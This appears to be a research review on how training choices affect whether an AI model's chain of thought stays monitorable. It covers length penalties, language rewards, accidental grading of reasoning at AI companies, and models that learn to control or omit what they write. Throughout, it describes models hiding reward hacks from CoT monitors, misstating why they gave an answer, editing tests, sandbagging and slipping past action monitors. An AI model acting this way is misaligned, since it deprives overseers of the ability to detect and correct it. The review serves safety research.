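To measure faithfulness, Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked whether a model's CoT on one case helps another model predict its answer on a similar case. For example, the first case might be a patient with a low genetic risk of diabetes, and the second an otherwise identical patient with a medium risk. If a_no is the predictor's accuracy without the CoT and a_cot its accuracy with it, then

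faithfulness gain = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

For Olmo3-7B before compression, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 77.9%, 38% of the possible improvement. The table compares the original model with versions trained under three of the length rewards, and includes accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Length reward | Average CoT on MATH-500 (tokens) | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Faithfulness gain |
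|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,050 | 92% | 38% |
| ThinkPrune | 3,410 | 93% | 39% |
| GLP | 1,467 | 90% | 30% |
| L1 with a 3,000-token target | 1,422 | 67% | 20% |

GLP and L1 led to CoTs of almost the same length, but accuracy differed by 23 percentage points. So length alone isn't enough to tell whether training removed repetition or necessary steps. L1 is meant to produce CoTs of a requested length, but here they were less than half that length.

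Across the three models tested, the faithfulness gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Most of the loss occurred because the models' answers became less consistent, and a CoT cannot help predict an answer that changes from one sample to the next. Before compression, Olmo3-7B's answers depended mainly on patients' glucose levels, and its stated reasoning gave glucose as the main factor. After training with L1, its stated reasoning still did so, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably.

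### When a shorter CoT hides more

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell that a user's political or personal views had swayed the model's advice. No compressed model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08, even when its CoTs were 70% shorter, because mentioning the user's views takes only one sentence, and the model usually still included it.

The researchers added a sentence to medical questions, presenting a wrong answer as what colleagues believed or what doctors usually diagnosed. On these questions, the strictest setting, L1 with a 512-token target, lowered g-mean² by more than 0.2 in all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3-4B. In some responses, the CoT no longer mentioned the added sentence. In others, it mentioned the sentence only as agreeing with a conclusion that the model had supposedly reached on clinical grounds.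 Among Qwen3-4B responses that gave the suggested answer, the share of this second kind rose from 11% to 37%. These responses are harder for a monitor to catch than omissions, because the CoT mentions the added sentence but misstates its role in the answer.

The loss was related to how much training had shortened the CoT relative to the original model, not to its absolute length. Olmo3-7B under the strictest setting wrote longer CoTs than Qwen3-8B under ThinkPrune, yet its g-mean² was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Requiring a fixed minimum number of tokens would therefore be a poor safeguard.

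These results look milder than Kaufmann and colleagues predicted. They expected length penalties to reduce monitorability and, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues note, confirmed this in toy tasks with a penalty on text beyond a threshold. The findings are compatible if that threshold was too short for the necessary reasoning, while most of the other settings allowed more text than the reasoning needed.

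*Monitorability Is Trainable* trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. On difficult science questions, its average combined grade for coverage and legibility also fell, from 3.79 out of 4 to 3.62 after 100 steps and 3.48 after 200. The fall is small, but it could understate the damage because these grades did not detect the concealment in Anwar and colleagues' experiment.

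The same paper tests more directly what the penalty removed. The researchers looked for passages in the CoT that measurably changed the probability of the model's final answer. Compression shortened the average CoT from 71 sentences to 24, while the frequency of these influential passages went from 29.0% to 26.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Their frequency should have risen if the penalty had removed only idle text, so it seems to have removed influential and idle passages at about the same rate.

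Models may have trouble learning to do long chains of steps without writing them out. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) proves, for a simple logical problem, that the training signal for doing steps internally shrinks exponentially with the number of steps the model has to skip. On problems that need many dependent steps, too strong a length penalty should therefore lead to wrong answers more often than to hidden reasoning. Results for Qwen3-8B are consistent with this. Lewis-Lim and colleagues shortened its average CoT on MATH-500 from 4,406 tokens to 855 with almost no loss of accuracy, but at 347 tokens, on a smaller sample, accuracy was only 68%. A developer who tracks accuracy on hard problems would notice such a drop. But accuracy wouldn't drop if the model left out an admission that a colleague's opinion settled the matter, because the model can give the same answer without it.

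Accuracy tests can miss other harms. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B refused 68.8% of harmful requests before L1 training and 58.8% after it, while its scores on multilingual questions improved. Adding "Be concise." to the instructions, without L1 training, lowered refusals to 63.0%. This suggests that part of the drop comes from reasoning briefly, not only from damage to the model's safety training.

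### Rewards for language and style

Developers have used rewards to control the language of the CoT since the first widely copied reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero, an earlier version of the model, wrote CoTs that were hard to read and mixed languages. To correct this, DeepSeek fine-tuned its next model on thousands of conversational examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning that included a reward for consistent language. The reward was the share of tokens in the target language, according to *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026).

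A reward for reasoning in one target language is orthogonal to most output rewards, because the same steps can usually be written in any language. It also makes the CoT more legible to people who read only that language. However, it can lower accuracy, because models reason better in some languages than in others. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that forcing a bilingual model to answer Chinese mathematics questions only in Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, but that mixing languages hurt accuracy on another set of questions.

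Training reduces the loss of accuracy from reasoning in the language of the question, but doesn't eliminate it. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on Ukrainian problems wrote only 0.3% of its words in Ukrainian. Language rewards and a similar intervention raised this to 82–88%, but there was still a trade-off with accuracy. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in eleven languages. They gave the language reward only for correct answers and made it worth half as much as correctness. Models rewarded for reasoning in the language of the question did so 95% of the time. On average, they scored 1.3 to 4.1 points below those rewarded for reasoning in English, and the gap was widest in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

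Dobler and colleagues used the reward only where at least 2.5% of a model's CoTs were already in the target language, because there had to be some target-language CoTs to reinforce.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, but some models learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a counter that relies on spaces would find very few. The penalty didn't conflict with the task, but it still made those models' CoT unreadable to anyone who knew only English.

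Style rules may also have a drawback that the framework doesn't measure. METR's fine-tuning experiment raised CoT controllability with only 240 examples of following instructions about the CoT. Rewarding a model for writing in capitals or avoiding certain words could likewise teach it to control its CoT more precisely, which could help it hide something if it later had a reason to.

### Recognising conflict before training

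The framework is most useful if a developer can classify a pair of rewards in advance. This is easy for capitals but harder for a penalty on mentioning hacks, because the developer would have to know whether a hack can earn the output reward, and a developer who knew of one would normally fix the task. For example, OpenAI learned of the two hacks that spread through its programming tasks only when the model began using them.

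A penalty for mentioning hacks is useful only if the model can sometimes gain from hacking, and in those cases the penalty conflicts with the output reward. It is therefore safest to assume that any penalty on describing misbehaviour will conflict with the output reward somewhere in a large set of tasks.

The relation can also change during training, because a reward for sound steps may stop being aligned once the model no longer needs them. A length limit that leaves plenty of room on most problems will be too tight on the hardest ones. Developers could check for this in short trial runs by comparing the monitor's g-mean² with and without the CoT reward on tasks where they know which runs are bad. But Anwar and colleagues' model improved for 400 steps before it got worse, so a trial that ended at step 300 would have made the penalty look beneficial. Baker and colleagues also suggest rewarding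 steps in only part of the CoT and leaving the rest free, though some of the effect could still spread to the free part because the same weights produce both.

Classifying the two rewards doesn't help when the CoT becomes misleading without any CoT reward. This happened in two of Anwar and colleagues' environments under the task reward alone. One was a set of hard mathematics problems on which any negative number counted as correct. In the other, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, and any statement that compiled was accepted, including a trivial one unrelated to the theorem. The models learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then use the loophole, and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. These results agree with those of Yan and Hewitt, whose models wrote CoTs about the task in the prompt while hacking their rewards.

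Baker and colleagues' baseline also had a faulty output reward, but its CoT became more revealing as it trained. This may be because its hack took more work. The model had to find the test files and decide how to change them, whereas the mathematics hack needed only a minus sign and no planning. The mathematics prompts also hinted at the loophole, which made it even easier to use without discussion.

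So the prediction that monitorability falls only when rewards conflict is best supported as a claim about the effect of adding a CoT reward to a training run. It doesn't guarantee that a run with aligned or orthogonal rewards will end with an informative CoT. Spillover from penalties on the output could perhaps count as an indirect CoT reward, but a model that hides its reasoning after reading documents about a monitor, as one did in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, has received no direct or indirect CoT reward. A developer also can't classify a CoT reward that it applies unknowingly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when graders saw the CoT by accident.

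## Accidental grading of reasoning at AI companies

A company can grade reasoning without intending to. During reinforcement learning, software sends each response to the program or model that scores it. If the software includes the CoT with the answer, the score can depend on both. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that this had happened during the training of models they later released.

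When Baker and colleagues made every reward depend on a monitor's assessment of the CoT, their model learned to hide its cheating. In the accidents, graders received the reasoning in only a small share of training episodes (complete attempts at a task) and may have ignored most of it. It is therefore unclear how much pressure it takes to change a production model's reasoning.

### Exposure and pressure

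A grader can receive a CoT without the CoT affecting the score. A program that extracts only the final number from the whole response will give the same score whatever the reasoning contains. But a language model asked to rate the whole response might give a lower score if the CoT is confused or alarming.

Let N be the number of episodes in a training run, f the share in which the grader sees the CoT, and s the share of those in which seeing it changes the score. Then

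episodes with a changed reward = N · f · s

If the grader sees the CoT in 8% of episodes and the CoT changes the reward in 0.1% of those, it changes the reward in 80 episodes per million. If the grader sees the CoT in only 1.5% of episodes but the CoT changes the reward in 1% of those, the total is 150 per million. So you can't rank the incidents by severity using only the share of exposed episodes, which is what companies usually report. The direction of the changes matters too. A grader that reacts to the CoT at random mostly adds noise, while one that always marks down the same kind of statement teaches the model to stop making it.

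### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI built a system that detects training on the CoT and found its cases by running it on past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders with access to the CoT scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI published its investigation in May 2026, after Redwood Research reviewed a draft.

OpenAI measured how often graders that could see the CoT reached the same verdict as graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the CoT and had slightly different prompts.

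OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score developed by Guan and colleagues, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The grading could still have lowered monitorability, because reinforcement learning can raise it for other reasons, as Xiong and colleagues found in small models, and such a gain could cancel out the loss. OpenAI therefore reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the grading had not affected the score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

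In separate experiments, OpenAI applied various amounts of pressure to CoTs and found that none was enough to change the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning was. In all but one of these experiments, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any released model.

Together, these results make it unlikely that the accident had a large, general effect on the models' reasoning. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. The reviewer also noted that OpenAI had not shared the evidence for some of its reassurances, so the post would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

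### How an average can miss a rare change

The remaining concern is a change too rare to affect the averages. Redwood's reviewer imagines that in 0.1% of the episodes scored by the affected grader, the model mentions in its CoT that it has a power-seeking goal. The grader lowers the reward in those episodes and nowhere else. As a share of all episodes, that is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (The review puts the product at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. That figure would be right for a grader that reacted to 1% of the CoTs it saw.)

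OpenAI's comparison of graders could not detect an effect this small. Redwood thinks two graders without access to the CoT could plausibly disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ. In a sample of 1,000 responses, that is about 30 disagreements. The hypothetical penalty would add one more, while chance alone would typically shift the count by about five in either direction.

The monitorability score could also fail to reflect it. Its tests cover things like planted hints and hacked programs, which the model could still discuss as openly as before. Even if the tests included remarks about goals, a rare loss would barely change the score. If a monitor could no longer catch one in a thousand of the bad cases it used to catch, a g-mean² of 0.72 would fall only to about 0.719.

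A penalty that applies in only 1.5% of episodes can still affect training, because it always falls on the same kind of sentence. The other 98.5% of episodes don't counteract it unless stating the goal correlates with better answers. The effect weakens as the model states the goal less often, because there are fewer statements to penalise.

The number of penalised episodes depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI keeps confidential. Redwood's reviewer guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per episode, that would be a billion episodes, and the rare penalty would apply to 15,000 of them. METR used far fewer demonstrations, only 240, to raise CoT controllability. A model learns more from a demonstration than from a penalty, but 15,000 consistent penalties could still have affected the model's reasoning.

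OpenAI's dose experiments are good evidence about the properties they measured, but their main limit is that other properties may change faster. A model might need a lot of pressure to change its general tone of confidence, but much less to drop a kind of remark it rarely made anyway. The reviewer asked OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to the one at issue, such as rare mentions of misaligned aims.

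The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the grading had led the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things. OpenAI staff said they thought the imagined scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may well have read enough training transcripts, or had models read enough, to notice a goal that came up once in a thousand episodes.

Even in that case, a monitor would probably catch a model that tried to do something damaging, since its CoT would tend to reveal the attempt. But the company would lose early evidence of bad aims, because someone reading ordinary transcripts would find no sign of them. Later models trained on this model's outputs might also inherit the problem.

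### Anthropic's three incidents

The exposure at Anthropic was more extensive. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to the CoT in about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, engineering and mathematics. In some cases the code included preference models, whose scores could have depended on how the reasoning sounded. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

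Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports earlier cases. A different error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the 8% error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but one result suggests it might have. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long CoTs, while earlier models succeeded in almost none. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its CoT.

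However, the grading may not be the cause. Mythos Preview was generally much more capable than its predecessors, and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had been trained with the same error, so comparing the two can't isolate the error's effect. Other tests of secrecy gave mixed results. On a second side-task test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus depending on the setting, and it was worse than Opus 4.6 at protecting a password over a long conversation.

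Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well. This is evidence that the model was not encoding hidden information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. The test can't show whether the model had stopped mentioning something, because a paraphrase of an incomplete CoT is also incomplete.

A reader of Redwood's post suggested that CoT controllability might differ between the exposed tasks and others, such as software engineering. Comparing them would be an easy check but not a decisive one, because the tasks differ in other ways and a habit learned in office work could spread to programming through the shared weights.

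The two companies also have different amounts at stake. When OpenAI released its monitorability tests (Guan et al.), it described CoT monitorability as an important part of its safety strategy. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's CoT gives a complete account of its reasoning. It relies on the narrower argument that a model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step reasoning about a topic that is missing from its CoT, because steps it doesn't write down have to fit within single passes through the network. Accidental grading could make a model disclose less of its reasoning without undermining that argument.

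### What it would have taken to notice

Redwood Research is more concerned about Anthropic's procedures than about the likely damage to the models. It speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Anthropic says that its errors reflect a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models.

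One of Redwood's suggestions is to read the exact input to the reward function for 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes were exposed, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The chance would be about 78% at OpenAI's 1.5%, but only about 1% at 0.01%. The person reading them would also have to know that the CoT wasn't supposed to be there. Redwood points out that early in development a company may not yet have a representative sample of its tasks, but it could at least have caught the error before training the next model.

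Developers need an automated test to find rarer errors. They can change only the CoT in a finished episode and see whether the reward changes. The same test could check for the rare penalty that OpenAI's averages might miss. If a developer inserted a statement of a power-seeking goal into several hundred CoTs and the grader's scores didn't change, that penalty would be much less plausible.

Reading a model's CoTs is a less reliable way to find out whether someone has graded them. In the same post, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently not grading its models' CoTs, partly because the models seemed so willing to state their intent to misbehave. Soon afterwards, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some CoTs.

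### Google's run and why the results differ

Evidence from Google suggests a larger effect. A forum post quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run in which graders saw the reasoning. Unverbalised hacking (reward hacking that the CoT doesn't mention) rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run whose graders couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

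| Case | Exposure | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of episodes | Grader agreement and a broad monitorability score | No clear change |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes | Tests of secrecy and of paraphrased reasoning | Slightly better control of the CoT on one test, cause unknown |
| Google, small run | Graders saw the reasoning | Hacks missing from the CoT | Rise from 11.2% to 36.4% |

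These results are compatible. The strength of the pressure probably differed, but the share of episodes in which graders saw the reasoning is a poor measure of it. A small run could put more pressure on each CoT than a huge run in which graders saw it in one episode out of 67. If a grader changes its score sharply whenever it reads about a hack, and the model hacks often, the model will receive that signal many times even in a short run.

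The tasks also matter. The conflict between rewards that Kaufmann and colleagues warn about arises only if the model can exploit a loophole and the grader penalizes it for admitting that it did. The exposed tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic may have had few loopholes, or graders that ignored such admissions.

Google's measure was also the most likely to reveal this kind of damage, because it counted hacks that were not mentioned in the CoT. OpenAI's score averages over many kinds of test, most of which are unrelated to what a grader might have penalised. SHADE-Arena measures whether a model can hide something when told to, not whether it leaves things out unprompted.

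Researchers at Redwood expect training on the CoT mostly to affect what a model chooses to write when it doesn't need to, and to do much less to help it carry out hard reasoning silently. If they are right, easy hacks and passing remarks about goals would disappear from the CoT first, and a score based mainly on difficult problems would be slow to show the loss. The Google result fits this pattern, but a single small run can't establish it.

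### Other sources of the same pressure

In its review of OpenAI's investigation, Redwood Research argues that reasoning habits inherited from earlier models and spillover from rewards on the answer could plausibly be bigger threats to a production model's CoT than accidental grading.

Anthropic acknowledges two indirect ways its training could have shaped Mythos Preview's reasoning. First, the model began by learning from the reasoning of earlier Claude models, in a chain that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters with access to the CoT had also screened some of those transcripts. Second, Mythos Preview sometimes writes text resembling its private reasoning in its answers to users, which graders are supposed to see. Training that makes this text more agreeable could also make the CoT more agreeable.

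In an appendix to the Redwood Research post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into the CoT than OpenAI's models do. He thinks Anthropic's training is largely responsible, mainly because Claude doesn't sharply separate its thinking from its answers, and to a lesser extent because of the accidents. He gives no measurements, and his guess would be difficult to test from outside the company.

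If he is right, fixing the faulty reward code would restore only part of what Claude's CoT has lost. Redwood therefore thinks campaigners and company staff should not focus too heavily on preventing CoT grading. The fix is still worth making because it would take only a few weeks. Removing the other two influences would take far more work, since they are built into how companies train their models.

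## Monitoring that feeds no reward

Suppose a company corrects its reward code so that no grader sees the CoT. Its monitors can still read the CoT in every training run, but they don't affect the gradient if their outputs influence neither the rewards nor the choice of training data. They can then change the model's reasoning only through how the developer responds to the problems they find, or through what the model comes to believe about who reads its CoT. Monitors are also less useful if the model can misbehave without writing out its reasoning.

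### Repairing faulty tasks

OpenAI now monitors all its internal reinforcement learning and evaluations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes monitors that read both the CoT and the actions, rank problems by urgency and alert people who can stop the run. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitoring also reveals opportunities to improve alignment. Baker (2025), in *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, called CoT monitoring highly effective for catching misbehaviour while frontier models train.

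Developers can use such findings to repair faulty tasks. If a coding model's CoT shows that it passed by editing the tests, the developer can lock the test files and continue training. The developer still doesn't reward the CoT, but the output reward has changed, so later updates no longer reinforce the hack or the reasoning that came before it.

Repairing a task can work better than filtering its runs. In the earlier example with 60 cheats, discarding the 40 that the monitor flagged left 20 silent ones in the training data. If all 60 depended on editing the tests, locking the test files would remove the reward for all of them, including the 20 the monitor missed.

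Even a weak monitor can find a faulty task if the model hacks it often. With 64 hacked attempts and an independent 10% chance of catching each one, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 99.9%

False alarms complicate this, because at a false alarm rate of 1%, 64 honest attempts at a sound task would produce at least one flag 47% of the time. A developer would do better to compare the number of flags, which would average about six for the faulty task and fewer than one for the sound task.

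The assumption of independence is harder to fix. If a hack is so easy that the model never needs to discuss it, the CoT may not mention it in any of the 64 attempts. A developer who finds faults mainly by reading CoTs will tend to miss such tasks and repair the ones where models discuss their hacks. Hacking should become rarer overall, but a larger share of what remains could be invisible in the CoT. This is one way the selection effect that Korbak and colleagues worried about could arise.

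OpenAI's overview doesn't measure how repairs affect a model's later reasoning. The closest evidence in the experiments described so far comes from Yan and Hewitt, whose models hacked far less often with a true reward than with a misspecified one. That suggests repairs can prevent much of the hacking. But no model's reward changed during training, so the comparison doesn't show whether a repair would stop a model that has already learned to hack silently. A developer could test this by copying a model when a monitor finds a fault, then continuing to train one copy on the faulty task and the other on the repaired one.

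The number of flags is a poor measure of success. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models misbehaved in 2% of tasks, but the monitor caught 80% of cases for Sol and 40% for Astra, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, so a difference in detection probably isn't the whole explanation, but the comparison needs an estimate of how many cases the monitor missed for each model.

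### Whether models can control what they write

A model that expects someone to read its CoT can act on that expectation only if it has some control over what it writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, presents CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that test this ability. Each task adds an instruction about the CoT to a problem from an existing benchmark. The model might be told to write only in lowercase, avoid certain relevant words or add a given word to every sentence. The benchmarks cover difficult academic questions, software engineering and the use of software tools.

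The score is the share of CoTs that follow the instruction, and it ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. OpenAI also measured how well the models controlled their visible answers, which helps distinguish difficulty controlling the CoT from difficulty with the instruction itself. Models often noted in the CoT that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

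Telling the models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised their scores slightly but noticeably. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would raise the scores further. The prompts it found worked on the instructions used in the search but helped little with new kinds of instruction.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their chain of thought (CoT) than smaller ones, though the advantage levelled off. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced the score of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded in March that CoT controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low.

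Six months later, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar increase in a separate test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. Researchers gave the instruction in both tests, so the results show what the model can do when asked but provide little evidence of what it would choose to do.

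One of OpenAI's examples is a physics question with an instruction to alternate capital and lowercase letters in the CoT. GPT-5.5 spent much of its CoT discussing whether to comply and then wrote normally. Sol switched to symbols, which have no case, but didn't meet the requirement. Astra alternated the letters from the first word while setting out the calculation. All three chose the right answer.

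In another example, Astra was asked which official had a given nickname and told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a desk in its CoT and still answered correctly. A model that already knows the answer doesn't need its CoT to work it out, so it can write whatever the instruction requires. High controllability can therefore result partly from needing the CoT less.

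### What changes when a model knows about the monitor

OpenAI tested Astra's reaction to monitoring by instructing it to attack a decoy target, since it rarely did so unprompted. A monitor that read only the CoT caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention a monitor. It caught substantially fewer when OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Astra also wrote much less reasoning in that case. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught every attack.

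The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the change came from the prompt, not training. Read-only monitoring can therefore change a CoT without any gradient if the model knows it is being monitored. But mentioning the monitor made little difference in a test where Astra had to answer multiple-choice questions badly on purpose. The CoT monitor's detection rate for Astra fell below 11% only when OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection; the rate for Sol was nearly 100%.

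Even if a developer leaves the monitor out of the prompt, the model may have learned about monitoring elsewhere. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a model began to hide its reasoning after training on documents about a monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that pretraining data may now contain many accounts of AI companies reading CoTs. Future models might therefore assume that someone is reading theirs, regardless of their prompts.

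Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its CoT.

Suspicion that appears in the CoT is at least visible to a monitor, and a model can suspect a test without behaving differently. OpenAI therefore separates metagaming (reasoning about oversight) from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The two are hard to tell apart by comparing ordinary runs when the model raises the possibility of a test in 96% of episodes, because a sample of 500 would include only about 20 in which it didn't.

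AISI's warning covers more than test awareness. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. By December, pre-release tests indicated that this erosion had begun, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Some of the evidence concerns monitors that don't read the CoT. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, to include what a monitor can learn from actions and outputs. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out got past the restrictions without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of episodes, so its undetected successes made up about 16% of all episodes. AISI had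 also turned off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions.

### How much reasoning can stay unwritten

Even a model that makes no attempt to control its CoT can leave out reasoning that it doesn't need to write. AISI measures this no-CoT capability with mathematics competition problems, estimating how long each would take a strong student. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the problem length, in student time, at which it succeeds half the time without writing any reasoning.

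In September, AISI put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6. 凤凰网科技 reported later figures of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for any model tested before it. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the September problems during training, which would make its horizon look longer than it is. But a moderate overestimate wouldn't eliminate such a large difference.

As noted earlier, a long calculation doesn't fit into one pass through the network, so the model has to write down intermediate results. If a problem takes S dependent steps and one pass can do D of them, then

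number of passes ≥ S / D

With S = 600 and D = 60, the model needs at least ten passes and nine intermediate notes. If D rises to 120, five passes and four notes are enough. This is only a rough model, because steps of reasoning don't correspond neatly to layers of a network, but it shows why a model that can do more reasoning in each pass needs to write less for the monitor to read.

In its November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI examined what raises no-CoT capability. One factor was lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

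perplexity = exp(average pretraining loss per token)

A model's perplexity is 8 if it gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight, and 4 if that probability is one in four.

The link probably exists because human writing often gives results without the working. To predict the last word of "At three for £2, twelve pens cost eight", a model has to do the sum before it writes anything. Training to reduce the loss on millions of such sentences favours doing more of the calculation within a single pass.

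draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with the no-CoT capability of the models fine-tuned from them, and calls on all leading developers to publish the relationship. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to learn from more data, so the correlation alone doesn't show which of these differences matters. It is still worrying, because lowering the loss is the whole purpose of pretraining. A company can stop grading its CoTs, but it can't stop reducing perplexity without giving up much of what makes its models better.

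The other factor OpenAI identified is architecture. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a press report that Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes the next token by passing its internal numbers through some of the same layers more than once. A network with 80 layers that repeats 20 of them once has an effective depth of 100.

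Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write out long calculations, and recurrence alone is unlikely to explain a time horizon more than eight times Sol's. Some researchers object to even a small step in this direction because it could encourage competitors to go further.

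### Why reinforcement learning can push controllability both ways

The November study also found that reinforcement learning can raise CoT controllability. In March, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning lowered controllability more than tenfold in the OLMo model. Both results may be right, since "reinforcement learning" covers very different kinds of training.

Longer CoTs could explain some of the March result. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking the instruction in each sentence. It would comply throughout a 20-sentence CoT 82% of the time, but throughout a 250-sentence CoT only 8% of the time. If training on mathematics taught OLMo to write longer CoTs, its score could fall tenfold even if it controlled each sentence as well as before. Longer CoTs can't explain Astra's high score, because OpenAI compared Astra with the older models at similar CoT lengths.

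The training tasks are probably a bigger part of the explanation. OLMo was rewarded for solving mathematics problems, where following style instructions isn't rewarded. Companies also train their models on tasks where the output must follow many detailed instructions. The same weights produce the CoT, so skill at following such instructions could carry over to it, just as the effects of penalties on the output can. A model with more capacity may be better at applying that skill while solving a problem, which would fit the March finding that larger models have somewhat more control.

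Xiong and colleagues found, however, that training small models on instruction-following tasks made their CoTs easier to monitor. Such training might therefore give a model more control over its CoT and also make the CoT more informative when the model has no reason to hide anything. OpenAI calls controllability and no-CoT capability imperfect proxies for monitorability, and controllability could be misleading in this case.

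Data written by other models may also be a cause, and the November study found that it can raise controllability too. A new model could inherit reasoning habits from this data, such as following instructions in its CoT or avoiding certain subjects there. This might take little data, since 240 examples roughly tripled average controllability in METR's experiment.

Inheritance also makes it harder to tell what effect any single decision had, because a model's uninformative CoT may come from a CoT reward the developer used on an earlier model and has since dropped.

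A researcher could separate these explanations by training copies of one base model on mathematics, on instruction following and on a mixture of both, each with and without data from an earlier model. Comparing controllability at equal CoT lengths would remove the effect of longer reasoning. Testing each copy without a CoT would also help, because a model that no longer needs to reason in writing can follow almost any instruction about what to write.

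### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

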